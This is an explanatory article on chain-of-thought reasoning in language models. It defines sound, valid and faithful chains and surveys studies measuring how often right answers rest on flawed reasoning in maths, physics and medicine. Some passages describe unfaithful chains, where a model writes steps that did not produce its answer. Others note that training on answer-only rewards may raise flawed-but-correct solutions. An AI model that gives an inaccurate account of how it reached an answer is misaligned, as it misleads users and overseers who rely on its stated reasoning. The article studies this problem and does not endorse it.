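# Correct and Incorrect Reasoning in Chains of Thought, and What It Says About Factuality

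## What does it mean for a chain of thought to be correct?

A chain of thought, or chain, is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Suppose Jean has 30 lollipops, eats two, and packs the rest into bags of two. If asked how many bags she can fill, a model could answer "14" directly, or it could write a chain before answering, noting first that 28 lollipops remain and then that 28 divided by 2 is 14.

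A developer may read the steps in a chain of thought to find where a model went wrong, while a user who can't check the answer may read them for a reason to trust it. Good steps and right answers often go together, as both readers assume, but a model can also reach a right answer through bad steps or give a wrong answer after good ones. "Good steps" is also imprecise, because a step can follow logically from the earlier ones and still state something false.

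### How a language model writes a chain

A language model is a neural network trained to predict missing text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which one model predicts each token from a limited context, typically the tokens just before it. To write, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it and runs the model again on the longer text. The simplest rule always picks the most probable token, while others draw at random, weighted by probability.

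A chain comes out of the same loop. If *q* is the question, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the tokens of the chain and *a* is the answer, then the probability that the model writes that chain and that answer is

$$P(c, a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid q, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}) \times P(a \mid q, c_1, \dots, c_n)$$

The last factor depends on the whole chain, so an early mistake can affect everything after it, including the answer. The model may write a correction later, but the mistake stays in the text. No factor measures whether a statement is true or follows logically from earlier ones. Training makes a token probable if it fits the context, and a false date can fit a sentence about a painter. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model states a false or unsupported claim as fact. Mialon and colleagues note that hallucinations cause mistakes in arithmetic and in chains of thought.

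*Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the technique widely known. Without changing the models, the researchers put eight worked examples, with their steps written out, before each maths question, and the model continued in the same style. Their hardest arithmetic test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. Worked examples raised the share solved by Google's PaLM 540B (540 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts) from about 18% to about 57%, and the share solved by the older LaMDA 137B from 6.5% to 14.3%. The steps lowered accuracy for most models under 10 billion parameters, because these models wrote fluent chains that made no sense. Kojima and colleagues, whose work Mialon and colleagues summarise, soon got large models to produce chains without worked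 examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question.

Developers later began training reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before answering, without a special prompt. Reinforcement learning here means that the model produces many outputs, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes outputs like those more likely. The model still generates the chain one token at a time.

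Wei and colleagues explicitly left open whether any of this counts as reasoning. Mialon and colleagues also left the question open, because they thought the steps might only lengthen the context and so make the right answer a more likely continuation. They offered a modest working definition, in which reasoning gives the model more computation before it answers. That definition is enough for judging chains, because a reader can check a written step without knowing what happened in the network.

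### Validity, truth and faithfulness

A step is valid if it follows from the question and the earlier steps, whether or not those are true. Suppose a model is asked whether Leonardo da Vinci trained the painter Jackson Pollock, and it reasons that Leonardo lived in the 17th century and Pollock lived in the 20th, so Leonardo did not train Pollock. The inference is valid because, on those dates, their lives could not have overlapped. The first date is false, since Leonardo died in 1519, but the answer is still right.

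The example is adapted from a chain that LaMDA 137B wrote for this question. The original placed Leonardo in the 15th century, and Wei and colleagues printed it among their correct outputs. Changing one number makes a fact false, but the inference still holds and the answer is still correct. Strictly, both versions also need the premise that nobody lives for centuries. They leave it out, as a person would, so anyone who grades steps has to decide how much a step may leave unsaid.

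A chain can also fail in the opposite way, by drawing a bad inference from true statements. One question in the same collection of outputs is whether a sophist would use an épée. LaMDA's chain describes a sophist as someone skilled in persuasion and an épée as a type of sword, and concludes that a sophist could use one. Both descriptions are fair, but neither supports the conclusion. The answer key has "no", because the sophists taught in ancient Greece and the épée is a modern fencing weapon. Mialon and colleagues report that Press and colleagues called a related weakness the "compositionality gap", in which a model supplies the pieces correctly but fails to combine them. For example, it may state a celebrity's dates of birth and death correctly but get the person's age wrong.

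A chain of thought is sound if every step is valid and every factual claim is true, and flawed otherwise. How much each condition matters depends on the subject. The lollipop problem stipulates its own facts, so a model that copies them correctly is unlikely to make a false claim about the world, and soundness depends almost entirely on whether the steps are valid. A question about Leonardo gives no dates, so the model has to recall them from training and can get them wrong even if every step is valid. Factuality is whether the claims a model makes about the world are true. It applies to the final answer as well as the steps, and to answers given without any steps.

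A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, whether or not its reasoning is correct. A model might answer "no" to the Pollock question because the two names rarely appear together as teacher and pupil in its training text, then write a chain about the centuries even though they played no part in its answer. That chain could be perfectly sound and still be unfaithful. A chain that gives the wrong century is faithful if that error led to the answer. Nobody can tell these cases apart just by reading the chain, so researchers run experiments, such as altering a chain and checking whether the answer changes. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but that a full account of the computation behind the answer remained an open question.

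### Four combinations of chain and answer

A chain can be sound or flawed, and its answer can be right or wrong, which makes four cases. Apart from the altered date, the examples below paraphrase outputs of LaMDA 137B.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound chain** | Leonardo lived in the 15th century and Pollock in the 20th, so Leonardo did not train Pollock. | The thing that waits with you in a reception area is people. The answer is (e). (Option (d) was "people"; option (e) was "hotels".) |
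| **Flawed chain** | Leonardo lived in the 17th century and Pollock in the 20th, so Leonardo did not train Pollock. | One recipe has 20 instructions and another has twice as many, which is 40, so the two recipes have 40 instructions in all. |

The recipe chain fails in the ordinary way, with a reasoning mistake leading to a wrong answer. The model computed 40 for the second recipe but never added the 20 from the first. A grader who checks only the answer catches this failure.

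The altered Leonardo chain passes that grader. People who grade answers call this a false positive, meaning that a flawed chain counts as a success because its final answer is right and nobody checked the steps.

If every claim in a chain is true and every step follows, the conclusion is true as well. A sound chain can therefore have a wrong answer only if the answer is treated as a separate piece of text, which may not match the steps before it. In the reception-area example, the model picked the right option and then wrote the letter of another one. A reader who counts the final "so the answer is (e)" as a step would call the chain flawed and move the example down a row. We treat the answer as separate from the chain to distinguish a slip at the very end from an error in the argument.

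### The warning of 2022

In the final version of their paper, Wei and colleagues listed as a limitation that nothing guarantees a correct reasoning path, and that the paths can lead to both right and wrong answers. They called improving factual generation an open direction for future work. An earlier revision discussed the cost of running very large models and of writing examples for training, but did not list the correctness of the chains as a limitation. In the checklist that accompanied the paper, they went further and wrote that they did not suggest using such chains "in a factual manner or in any real-world scenario".

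"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports a manual check of 50 chains of thought from GSM8K problems that LaMDA 137B had answered correctly. According to the appendix, one chain reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. In that problem, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third of them go for a swim, another third go into a cave to eat, and the question is how many are left. LaMDA's chain calculates that 12 penguins swim and 12 go into the cave, then gives 12 as the answer without subtracting either group from 36. The correct calculation, 36 − 12 − 12, also gives 12.

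A generous reader could supply the missing subtraction and accept the chain as correct. But the authors attributed the correct answer to luck, and the recipe problem suggests they were right. LaMDA also stopped at the last number it had computed in that problem, and the number was wrong.

The number of lucky chains is uncertain. The appendix reports one, as does the main text of the paper's first version, but the main text of the final version reports two. The caption of a table in the appendix mentions seven imperfect chains, but the table shows six: the lucky one about penguins and five with minor blemishes. A second lucky chain would bring the total to seven, so one may have been left out of the appendix. The rate in the sample is therefore 2% or 4%, but fifty chains are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If two of the fifty were lucky, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere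 from about 0.5% to 14%.

How strictly Wei and colleagues read the chains matters more than the missing chain. One of the five "minor" cases asks how many pieces of pie guests took if there were 40 at the start of the evening and 14 at the end. LaMDA's chain has the guests eating 14 pieces and leaving 26, which is backwards, but it gives the correct answer, 26. Wei and colleagues passed it as correct arithmetic with inverted meaning. It fails the definition of a sound chain given above because two of its claims are false. Another chain puts eight windows in each of two houses, then twelve in each, and adds the two figures to reach the correct total of 20. Two more contain equations that are false as written, such as 60 − 1/3 = 40. A strict reader could fail five of the fifty chains.

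The authors also read 50 chains that had ended in wrong answers, and sorted them by what it would take to repair each one.

| Repair needed | Share of the 50 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A calculator, nothing else | 8% | The set-up is right and the arithmetic is wrong |
| A number in the wrong place | 16% | 15 × 30 where the problem called for 15 × 50 |
| One missing step | 22% | The two recipes |
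| Substantial edits | 54% | Gretchen's coins |

In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold coins than silver. Solving it takes a small equation, which gives 70 gold coins and 40 silver. LaMDA instead subtracted 30 from 110 to get 80 silver coins, and answered that 30 were gold. Fixing one step would not correct this chain. Nearly all of the 27 chains in this last group similarly misread the problem, and eight were also incoherent, with statements that did not follow from earlier ones or that contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

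All 50 chains needed some repair, so on these problems a wrong answer was a reliable sign of a flawed chain. But the flaws varied greatly in severity. A little under half of the chains needed only one correction, yet a grader who marks only answers gives them the same zero as the chain about Gretchen's coins.

The authors also read 45 wrong answers from PaLM 62B. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step, and seven to other errors, including hallucinations. The larger PaLM 540B got a substantial portion of each group right. In one problem, the task was to find how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from a 4-foot wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the feet to inches and divided to get 8. LaMDA and PaLM are long out of date, and the figures describe models that wrote steps because a prompt showed them how.

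Wei and colleagues thought they found few lucky chains because a GSM8K answer is a free-form number, which is hard to reach by chance. On multiple-choice and yes/no questions, they wrote, a model was much more likely to reach the right answer by an incorrect path, and all of their commonsense tests were of that sort. A blind guess succeeds half the time on a balanced yes/no test and one time in five when there are five options. The right answer is even easier to reach by an incorrect path on the Pollock question, because a chain could put Leonardo in almost any century before the 19th and the inference would still lead to "no". Wei and colleagues left the factual accuracy of such chains to future work, and later researchers have measured how often right answers have flawed chains behind them, using far larger samples.

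### What was already known about facts and explanations

For the factual half of the warning, the paper cited *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which gives a procedure for deciding whether a source supports a model's statement. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

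Their main example is a conversation about the musician George Harrison. A user asks about Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers that he was 25. The judge cannot test the sentence "he was 25 years old" as it stands, because it leaves open who "he" is and when he was 25. The judge therefore first expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out." The source passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release as November 1968. It doesn't mention his age, but a listener can do the subtraction and affirm the sentence. Most steps in a chain of thought need to be expanded in the same way, since a step like "so 28 are left" means nothing without the lines before it.

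Some cases depend on outside knowledge. For example, a passage may list the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system may state that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the judge also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy, and people differ in what they know.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately separated attribution from truth. Their test takes the source as given, and its quality is judged separately. If an encyclopedia page placed Leonardo in the 17th century, the false date in the altered chain would pass. The test can therefore show that a model did not invent a claim, but it can't show anything about factuality unless the source is trustworthy.

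The second work, *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022), looked at written reasoning directly. Ye and Durrett gave four language models short passages and questions, with worked examples that included explanations. They then judged the models' explanations for "factuality" and "consistency". They used "factuality" to mean that the explanation agreed with the passage, which is closer to attribution than to truth about the world. "Consistency" meant that the model's answer followed from the explanation as a human reader would understand it.

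In two of their examples, the explanation has one property without the other. In the first, the passage gives 24 as the number of volumes of a Japanese comic, and a decoy paragraph gives 64 for a different title. The model, InstructGPT, wrongly applied the 64 to the first comic, and its answer of 64 followed from that false fact. In the second, the question is whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. InstructGPT correctly gave Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Johnson's as 1808, but then contradicted those facts by answering "George Atzerodt".

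For exact measurement the authors built an artificial test. A passage lists who is a student or a plumber and who spends time with whom, and each question takes two of its sentences to answer. These are the results when the models wrote the explanation before the answer, as in a chain of thought:

| Model | Right answers | Explanation agrees with the passage | Answer follows from the explanation |
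|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3 | 46.8% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |

Ye and Durrett concluded that models tend to write explanations that are consistent with their answers but may not be factual. That describes the explanations written after the answer, of which between 81% and 96% were consistent on this test. It describes the chain-first results less well, since three of the four models in the table wrote chains that were factual more often than consistent. On a harder test built from encyclopedia passages, InstructGPT's explanations were more often consistent (91.2%) than factual (79.6%), even when they came before the answer. Which failure is more common seems to depend on the task and on whether the explanation or the answer comes first, and either failure alone makes a chain incorrect.

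Ye and Durrett worried most that the explanations, which were grammatical and looked convincing, could lead users to believe a wrong answer. But an explanation that misstated the passage usually came with a wrong answer, so these errors could help identify wrong answers. On the artificial test, Ye and Durrett had InstructGPT answer first and explain afterwards. From its five most likely answers, they chose the highest-ranked one whose explanation matched the passage, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The check was easy because each sentence of an explanation could be tested for an exact match with a sentence of the passage. On the realistic passages they had to count shared words instead, which they described as a weak signal of whether an explanation is correct.

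## How often does a right answer rest on flawed reasoning?

Wei and colleagues found that only one or two of 50 right answers were reached by luck through flawed reasoning, but they expected many more such cases on yes/no questions. A short calculation shows why both the form and the difficulty of a question affect how often this happens.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that a share *s* of a model's attempts are sound, and that every sound chain leads to the right answer. The remaining attempts, 1 − *s*, are flawed, and each has a probability *g* of hitting the right answer anyway. Right answers then make up *s* + (1 − *s*)*g* of all attempts, and the flawed share of right answers is

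$$F = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

These are the results for 2,000 attempts at three kinds of question:

| Kind of question | *s* | *g* | Sound and right | Flawed but right | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, middling difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |
| Free-form number, middling difficulty | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Very hard, few plausible answers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 | 95 | 49% |

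On the yes/no question, half of the flawed chains reach the right answer by chance, so a third of the right answers rest on flawed reasoning. Asking for a number removes nearly all of this luck. On the very hard question, a flawed chain succeeds only one time in twenty, but sound chains are so rare that flawed ones produce almost as many right answers. If the model improved until half its chains were sound, and flawed chains still succeeded at the same rate (*g* = 0.05), the flawed share of right answers would fall from 49% to about 5%. We should therefore expect right answers to rest on flawed reasoning often on yes/no questions of almost any difficulty, and on any question that a model can rarely solve properly.

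*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition to analyse a model's expected score when a grader checks only the answer. It assumes that *g* is small. That is reasonable if a flawed chain can reach the right answer only by luck, but some flaws do little harm. A model that makes a slip and corrects it two lines later has written a flawed chain but will usually still get the right answer. The value of *g* therefore depends on what counts as a flaw. When a study reports enough counts, we can calculate *g* by dividing the number of flawed chains with right answers by the total number of flawed chains.

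### Competition mathematics

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured one of the highest rates. They built MathOlympiadEval, a set of 204 competition problems, of which 146 require a final answer and the rest a proof. They took solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained with rewards for correct final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the solutions, using the official ones for reference, and different annotators reviewed each label in three rounds. A solution passed only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, without gaps or unjustified conclusions.

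The models answered 80.1% of the 146 problems correctly, but the annotators accepted only 39.7% of the chains. Among the right answers, 49.6% had sound chains. The annotators accepted the chains behind 28 of the 52 right answers to problems from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, and 30 of the 52 to olympiad-level problems from an online forum. They accepted none of the chains behind the 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). That sample is small, but the result fits the prediction that the flawed share rises when a model can seldom solve a problem properly.

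Luck can't explain most of these cases. The annotators rejected 88 chains, and 59 of those had the right answer, so *g* was 67%. Guessing the answers to olympiad problems would succeed far less often, so many of the rejected chains must have contained much of the work that the answer required. One of the annotators' error categories, "Solution by Guess", applies when a model tries a few specific cases, spots a pattern and states the general result without proving it. Such a solution would lose marks in a competition, but the pattern may be good evidence for the answer.

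Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied models that write many solutions to the same problem. In one common method, best-of-*N*, the model writes *N* solutions, a second model scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. They had people read the chosen solutions. Their main test was 90 problems from AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a blind guess is almost never right.

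A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, got 25 of the 90 AIME problems (27.8%) right when it wrote 256 solutions to each, and 4 of those 25 right answers (16.0%) had flawed chains. A related model, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers, got 27 problems (30.0%) right, 7 of them (25.9%) with flawed chains. The difference of three flawed chains could easily be chance, though Wang and colleagues suggested that the training might explain the higher rate.

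They also found that generating more solutions did not remove the problem. As the number of solutions, *N*, grew, accuracy generally rose both when a program checked the answers and when a person checked the whole solution, but a gap between the two measures remained. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* reports a similar limit in programming, where a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Generating more programs does not lower the probability that a wrong one passes, and weaker models had higher false positive rates.

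Wang and colleagues found a substantially higher rate of flawed chains with pass@*N*, which counts a question as solved if any of the *N* answers is right, than with best-of-*N*. The reason is that the extra questions pass@*N* counts as solved are mostly ones on which the model nearly always fails. In the formula, *s* is tiny for these questions, and with 256 attempts even a small *g* is likely to produce a right answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had already reported this effect for Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematics. It estimated, from a reading of solutions to 100 competition problems, that 8% of right answers were false positives. The estimate rose to 30% for problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong but a single one of its 256 attempts was right.

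Wang and colleagues also found errors in only 2 of 69 solutions with right answers from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. They judged only the final write-up, not the long chain before it, so the low error rate may overstate the improvement. In both flawed cases, the long chain was correct and the write-up was wrong. Many of the other write-ups left out so much that the annotators found it hard to verify the reasoning.

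Ye and colleagues took about 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Claude judged that 26.28% of the right answers contained flawed reasoning. In one example, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The solver has to find the minimum number of weighings on a balance that will identify it. Qwen began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Genuine coins would not balance in that arrangement, so Qwen had no basis for the deductions it drew from the result. It still gave the right answer, which is two.

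### Frontier models on physics questions

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied much stronger models and also recorded what each error did to the argument. Their questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They kept text-only physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer, which was meant to reduce guessing. After they set some aside for a pilot study and dropped others that were badly posed, 79 remained. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to each question in numbered steps, which made 237 chains. The researchers found that the official answer was wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they had read closely, and they used corrected answers for 14 of the 79.

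They counted a step as an error if it made a false claim about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the chain's own earlier steps, even if the model later corrected the claim or never used it. They did not count trying an approach and then dropping it as an error, but they did count any false statement made along the way. They also did not count a missing proof as an error if the claim was plausible and not demonstrably false.

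Of the 237 chains, 154 had the right answer. Of those, 24 (15.6%) contained at least one error and 130 contained none. All 83 chains with wrong answers contained an error. The researchers then sorted the 24 chains by how their errors affected the argument.

In eight chains, the model corrected the error before the conclusion or made it while exploring an approach. One question asked for the largest possible value of a rank, a whole number that describes a quantum channel. The model claimed that a related rank was one, calculated several steps later that it was *d*, and then reached the correct formula.

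Seven more chains contained false claims that weren't needed to answer the question. For example, one question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it passed through a slab whose properties change over time. The model wrongly treated the wave's spatial frequency as fixed, an error that affects the wave's phase but not its amplitude.

Another seven had errors in numbers or algebra that left the result unchanged. In one, the model introduced the same wrong factor into two parts of a calculation. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so multiplying the two parts together cancelled it.

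Only two of the 24 had a load-bearing error, meaning an error in a step that the argument for the answer depends on. One question was about a violin with a mute on its bridge. It asked which group of parameters in a model of the violin had changed, and whether the last parameter in that group had gone up or down. That parameter was a resonance frequency, but the language model's reasoning was about an amplitude. It predicted that the amplitude would fall, and answered "down". The answer was right because the mute's added mass also lowers the resonance frequency.

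Luck can therefore still produce a right answer to an exact-answer question. This question had a yes/no question inside it, and the other lucky case asked for a count where the correct answer was three. Both answers were easier to reach by accident than a long decimal would have been.

Two load-bearing errors in 154 right answers is a rate of 1.3%. If we treat the chains as independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 4.6%. Yeadon and colleagues present the two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how common they are. Still, the counts show that *g* depends heavily on which errors we include. If we count every error, 24 of 107 flawed chains reached the right answer, so *g* is about 22%. If we count only load-bearing errors, and assume that every wrong answer came from one, *g* falls to 2 in 85, or about 2%.

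The figure of 24 is also uncertain, because labellers often disagree about what counts as an error. Physicists labelled 174 of the chains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also labelled the chains through a structured debate, so GPT-5.5 helped to label its own work. On the chains that both groups labelled, the physicists and the models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the answer was right, and 79.3% of the time on whether the chain contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and did so for 16 of the 24 flawed chains with right answers.

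People often disagreed too. In the pilot study, six annotators labelled the same 18 chains. Any two of them agreed on whether there was an error 85.9% of the time, but on the exact step only 43.4% of the time. They disagreed mainly about how to treat exploratory reasoning, which also accounts for many of the repaired errors in the main study. The correct answers were available during labelling, which may have biased the results in the other direction by making subtle errors easier to miss in chains that ended correctly.

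A second measurement of frontier models, in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), gives much higher figures, but it measures how often solutions take a shortcut, which is slightly different. An automated auditor put the shortcut rate for the three strongest models at 31% in mathematics, about 13% in physics and about 21% in chemistry. Annotators with PhD-level training also labelled 300 solutions across the three subjects, and using their labels to correct for the auditor's mistakes raised the estimates to about 37%, 22% and 38%.

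A solution can take a shortcut without stating anything false, so these figures don't contradict the physics study. They suggest that counting false steps can miss solutions that avoid the intended work. The expert and the auditor agreed much less often on the type of shortcut than on whether there was one. In the 67 solutions where both saw a shortcut, they put it in the same category less than half the time.

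### Medical rationales

Medical exams test facts about the world and usually offer a choice of answers, so high rates would be no surprise there.

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* tested GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, on *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenges, which are quiz questions that ask for a diagnosis or a similar judgement from a medical image. GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians, but 35.5% of its right choices came with a flawed rationale. The most common flaw was misreading the image, which affected 27.2% of right choices. This makes the 35.5% hard to compare with the figures from mathematics, where the models worked from text. Still, a false description of an image is a false claim, and it could mislead a doctor who relied on it even if the diagnosis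 was correct.

*Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool* found a much lower rate in pharmacology. ChatGPT answered 178 of 234 multiple-choice questions correctly, and six of those answers (3.4%) had an incorrect rationale. One person, the study's author, judged all the rationales. Ten of the 56 wrong answers had correct rationales, so sound reasoning does not always lead to the right answer.

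The share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning can be considerably higher when reviewers count errors of fact as well as errors of inference. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* reports a review of 50 chains that InstructGPT wrote for questions from the US medical licensing exam. Of the 16 that ended in the right answer, two contained an incorrect reasoning step and four showed incorrect or insufficient knowledge. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates why a study of factual questions needs to report the two kinds of error separately.

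Newer evidence from hospital records is somewhat better, although it does not give a rate for right answers alone. *MERLIN-DDx* (2026) reports a blinded audit of rationales that Qwen3-32B wrote for 42 hospital admissions. Reviewers judged the diagnostic rationales clinically valid in about 92% of cases. When the model had to assign a specific diagnostic code, only 67% of the rationales supported the code it chose.

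### Why the rates differ so much

The measured rates run from about 1% to about 50%:

| Study | Model | Questions | Judge | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* | Minerva 62B | Competition maths | The authors | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Two small Qwen maths models | AIME, best of 256 | Human annotators | 16% and 26% |
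| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | AIME | Human annotators, final write-up only | 3% |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Olympiad maths | Maths graduate students | 50% |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths | Claude | 26% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very hard physics | Physicists and models | 16% with any error, 1% with a load-bearing one |
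| *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* | GPT-4V | Medical images, multiple choice | Medical experts | 36% |
| *Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool* | ChatGPT | Pharmacology, multiple choice | One reviewer | 3% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how studies define an error. Wang and colleagues give one solution as an example of a logical error even though its answer is correct. The problem asks for the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| when the quadratic *ax*² + *bx* + *c* stays between −1 and 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1. The model assumed that the best quadratic takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at *x* = 0, ½ and 1. This gave it 8*x*² − 8*x* + 1 and the correct answer, 17, but it never showed that no other quadratic gives a larger value.

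Wang and colleagues marked this chain as flawed, and the standard in MathOlympiadEval would reject it too. It would probably pass under the physics study's rules, because the assumption turns out to be right and those rules don't count an omitted proof as an error. But the physics rules treat a chain as flawed if it makes a false statement and then corrects it, while Wang and colleagues accept such a chain. So neither standard is stricter overall, and the 16% from physics can't be compared directly with the 50% from MathOlympiadEval.

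Right answers also rest on flawed reasoning more often when problems are harder. The clearest evidence comes from studies that varied difficulty while keeping the same model and judges. For Minerva, the rate of false positives was below 5% on the easiest of five difficulty levels and 30% on the hardest, although it did not rise at every level in between. Wang and colleagues also found that the rate rose with difficulty across three sets of problems. The flawed solutions were longer on average than all solutions with right answers, but length did not explain the whole pattern, since the set with the highest rate did not have the longest flawed solutions.

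The choice of problems can raise or lower the false-positive rate even when the model stays the same. Yeadon and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions, where lucky answers are most likely. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) instead used 32 problems on which every right answer from a baseline model had been a false positive. The false-positive rates on these problems ranged from 4 of 29 for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Because the problems were chosen for being easy to get right for bad reasons, these rates would overstate how often the same models get lucky on ordinary problems.

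The judge can also make mistakes, especially when it is a model. When eight models tried to identify the flawed physics chains without seeing the correct answer, their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.84, where guessing would score 0.5. Claude's figure of 26.28% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B could therefore be too high or too low, and it can't be corrected without human labels for the same chains. People are usually better judges, but the physics annotators disagreed often enough to change a rate by several percentage points.

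The effect of a model's age is harder to judge because researchers tend to give newer models harder questions. A better model raises *s* and a harder question lowers it, so the two changes can cancel out. LaMDA solved 14.3% of its grade-school problems in 2022, and two lucky chains in 50 would put its *g* at about 0.7%. For load-bearing errors in the 2026 physics chains, *g* is about 2%. Each estimate is based on only two lucky chains, so the difference means little, but in both cases seriously flawed chains very rarely reached the right answer.

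## How can flawed reasoning reach the right answer?

On questions with exact answers, luck explains few of the right answers that flawed chains of thought reach. Sometimes the mistake doesn't affect the answer. In other cases, the model guesses a pattern that happens to be true, or it already has the answer and writes steps that don't lead to it.

Mang and colleagues, in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified such cases by hand. They studied a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, that they had trained with rewards for right final answers only. They collected 680 of its solutions, four to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which flawed solutions had ended in right answers. Four PhD students then checked the solutions and revised the list, which has six types:

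| Type | Count | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped precondition | 34 | Uses an operation without checking that it is allowed |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Tests some examples and declares a rule |
| Miracle step | 21 | Jumps from invalid or disconnected steps to the right result |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | Assumes something convenient that happens to hold |
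| Irrelevant error | 15 | Makes a mistake that does not affect what the question asks for |

A single solution can contain several of these flaws. One could judge how serious a flaw is by correcting the faulty step, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the answer still follows.

### Errors that leave the argument standing

Suppose a question asks for |*x*|, the size of *x* without its sign, and a model finds *x* = −5 when the true value is 5. The answer is 5 either way. Correcting the sign changes nothing that comes after it, so this is an irrelevant error.

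The error matters even less if it comes after the argument has ended. In one of the test problems, a process reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up by 2 and then reflects it in the *y*-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. In one solution, the model derived that a single round takes (*x*, *y*) to (−*x*, 2 − *y*), so two rounds return any point to its starting position, and so do six. The starting point was therefore (−7, −1). With the proof complete, the model then checked the answer round by round and wrote (7, 1) where it should have written (7, 3).

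Skipped preconditions, the most common type, range from harmless to serious. A model asked for the sum of the solutions of *x*² = 2*x* might divide both sides by *x*, get *x* = 2 and answer 2. But dividing by *x* is only allowed if *x* is not zero, and zero is the other solution. The answer is still right because adding zero doesn't change the sum. If the question had asked how many solutions there are, the same chain would have given one instead of two. If the problem had said that *x* was positive, the division would have been valid, and the chain would have lacked only a line justifying it.

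A model can also fix its own mistake. Mang and colleagues did not count errors that the model openly corrected, but some other studies do. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether the passage a model is given to read supports each step of its chain. Of the chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In one of its case studies, the model partly recognised a mistake and adjusted its conclusion but left the earlier errors in the text.

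### Errors that remove the support

In the remaining types, correcting the faulty step leaves a gap that only new reasoning can fill.

A model might test *n* = 1, 2 and 3 in *n*² + *n*, get 2, 6 and 12, and conclude that the result is always even. It would be right, because *n*² + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1), and one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. But the same test would support the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime, since the first three values are 43, 47 and 53. That pattern continues up to *n* = 39 and fails at *n* = 40, where the expression equals 1,681, or 41 × 41. Testing a few values can suggest a rule, but it can't show that the first claim is true and the second is false.

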